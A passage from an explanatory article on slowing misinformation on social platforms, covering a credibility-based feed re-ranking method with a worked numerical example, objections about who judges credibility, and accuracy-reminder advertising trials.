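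A search answer has the most room to explain the evidence, but readers see it only if they are suspicious enough to search. It doesn't make the post less prominent, and readers who get the answer there may not visit the publisher that did the checking. Google also rarely shows AI Overviews for very recent topics, so search answers suit old rumours better than new ones.

### Putting credibility into the ranking

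A platform would have to let evidence about a claim affect where a post appears in order to slow the post directly. Li and Gao's gate, which holds back posts that people share without discussing, did little to demote misleading claims because it lacked such evidence. Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026) propose a method that uses it in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*. The method scores each post's credibility, then rearranges the feed to move credible posts up without straying too far from the platform's own order.

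The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines human ratings with an AI label. When a note calls a post misleading, each "helpful" rating of the note counts against the post, and each "not helpful" rating counts in the post's favour. A language model also searches news articles and labels the post misleading or not, and its label counts as much as ten ratings. If the model finds no problem with a post, but 30 people rate a critical note helpful and 10 rate it unhelpful, the ten unhelpful ratings and the AI's ten make 20 out of 50 in the post's favour, so the score is 0.4. As more people rate the note, the AI's label matters less.

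The method then looks for the order, $\sigma$, with the highest value of:

$$\sum_p \lambda^p c_{\sigma(p)} - \alpha \sum_p |p - \sigma(p)|$$

Here $\sigma(p)$ is the original position of the post now in position $p$, and $c_{\sigma(p)}$ is its credibility. The chance that the user scrolls as far as position $p$ is $\lambda^p$, so credibility counts most near the top. The second sum is the total number of places the posts have moved, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for each place.

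For example, suppose a feed shows an anecdote first (credibility 0.2), a sourced report second (0.9) and an interview third (0.6), with $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.04$. These numbers are invented.

| New order | Credibility the user can expect to see | Places moved | Value after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdote, report, interview | 1.043 | 0 | 1.043 |
| Report, anecdote, interview | 1.155 | 2 | 1.075 |
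| Report, interview, anecdote | 1.206 | 4 | 1.046 |

The best order moves the anecdote down one place. Halving $\alpha$ to 0.02 would move it to the bottom. Reordering removes no posts, and the platform can choose how far to depart from its own ranking.

Bayiz and colleagues tested the method on simulated feeds of 50 posts, ranked by likes, with 500 feeds for each year from 2021 to 2024. The method uses only the order of the posts, so they compared it with an ideal version that used the scores behind that order. For a user who looks at about five posts, the method came within 4% of the ideal trade-off between credibility and likes. The largest gap in any test was 7%. Since the method doesn't need the platform's scores, it could run as a browser extension without the platform's cooperation.

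This shows that a feed is easy to rearrange once the scores exist, but not whether the scores would be good enough. Every post in the test came from the Community Notes data, so somebody had already written a note on it. Hardly any posts in an ordinary feed have notes, so the score would depend on the AI alone. That score would be either 0 or 1, with no value in between for an anecdote that nobody can verify. The AI labels had an F1 score of 0.79 on PolitiFact claims, and searching the news helped only when articles from the time of the claim were available. The model, GPT-4o, is old, and a current one would probably do better, but it would still lack the evidence to check a stranger's story about their cat.

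### Objections to ranking by credibility

Critics can object that no one has the standing to make these judgments. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) argues that systems like Community Notes treat facts as open to consensus and negotiation. Bayiz and colleagues' score counts ratings without requiring agreement between people with different politics, so one side could push down posts it dislikes. Leaving the decision to the platform also raises concerns, because X runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes, and DiResta writes that X's owner frequently amplifies election conspiracy theories.

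One answer is to count only ratings that pass X's test of agreement. Another is to let readers choose whose scores to use. A browser extension would make this possible, but the people who see the most false content may be the least likely to install one. Glauser also cites research in which both Democrats and Republicans preferred experts to ordinary people as judges, but could trust a jury of ordinary people as much as experts, or more, if it was large, politically balanced and had discussed the case.

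In the earlier example of a checker that is right 85% of the time, only 23% of its "false" labels on an ordinary feed were correct. Wrong demotions are harder to contest than wrong labels, because readers can see a label and dispute it, while the author of a demoted post may never find out why it reached fewer people.

A cautious platform could demote only posts with a visible note. But such notes cover about 7% of false posts, and Slaughter and colleagues' figures for views imply that about 40% of a post's views come after the note. If X then halved the remaining views, the total reduction for false posts would be:

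$$0.07 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 1.4\%$$

Weighting by likes raises the 7% to 11% and the result to about 2%. Ranking can therefore have a large effect only if platforms act sooner and on weaker evidence, or get many more notes approved in time.

Questions to Grok could help with the second option. Indicator considers a burst of them a good sign that a post contains either viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim. Demoting such posts automatically would reduce the reach of surprising posts that are true, like the tweet about the helicopter over Abbottabad, and would let organised groups bury a post by asking Grok about it. Bobek and colleagues suggest using the questions to direct contributors' attention instead, which would do little harm if the post turned out to be true.

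The last objection is commercial. Cameron Martel, who led the experiment on warning labels, told Glauser that there seems to be "no corporate will to invest heavily" in this kind of moderation. The researcher Hause Lin described a Nigerian study in which celebrity messages against ethnic hatred made people less likely to share hateful content, but also reduced the time they spent on Twitter. Supporters of re-ranking can reply that Li and Gao's gate raised expected engagement per exposure, and that small changes to a feed should cost little. Both replies rest on simulations, which can't show whether people would return to the platform the next day.

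Platforms could also slow sharing without judging any post. Lin and colleagues tested advertisements reminding people to think about accuracy. Among users who had previously shared misinformation, the advertisements reduced such sharing by 2.6% in a Facebook trial with 33 million users, and by up to 6.3% in a Twitter trial with more than 157,000. The Facebook trial followed people for only an hour after each advertisement. Reminders avoid the dispute over who decides what is true, and they can appear before anyone has checked a claim. They probably help less with anecdotes than with news headlines.
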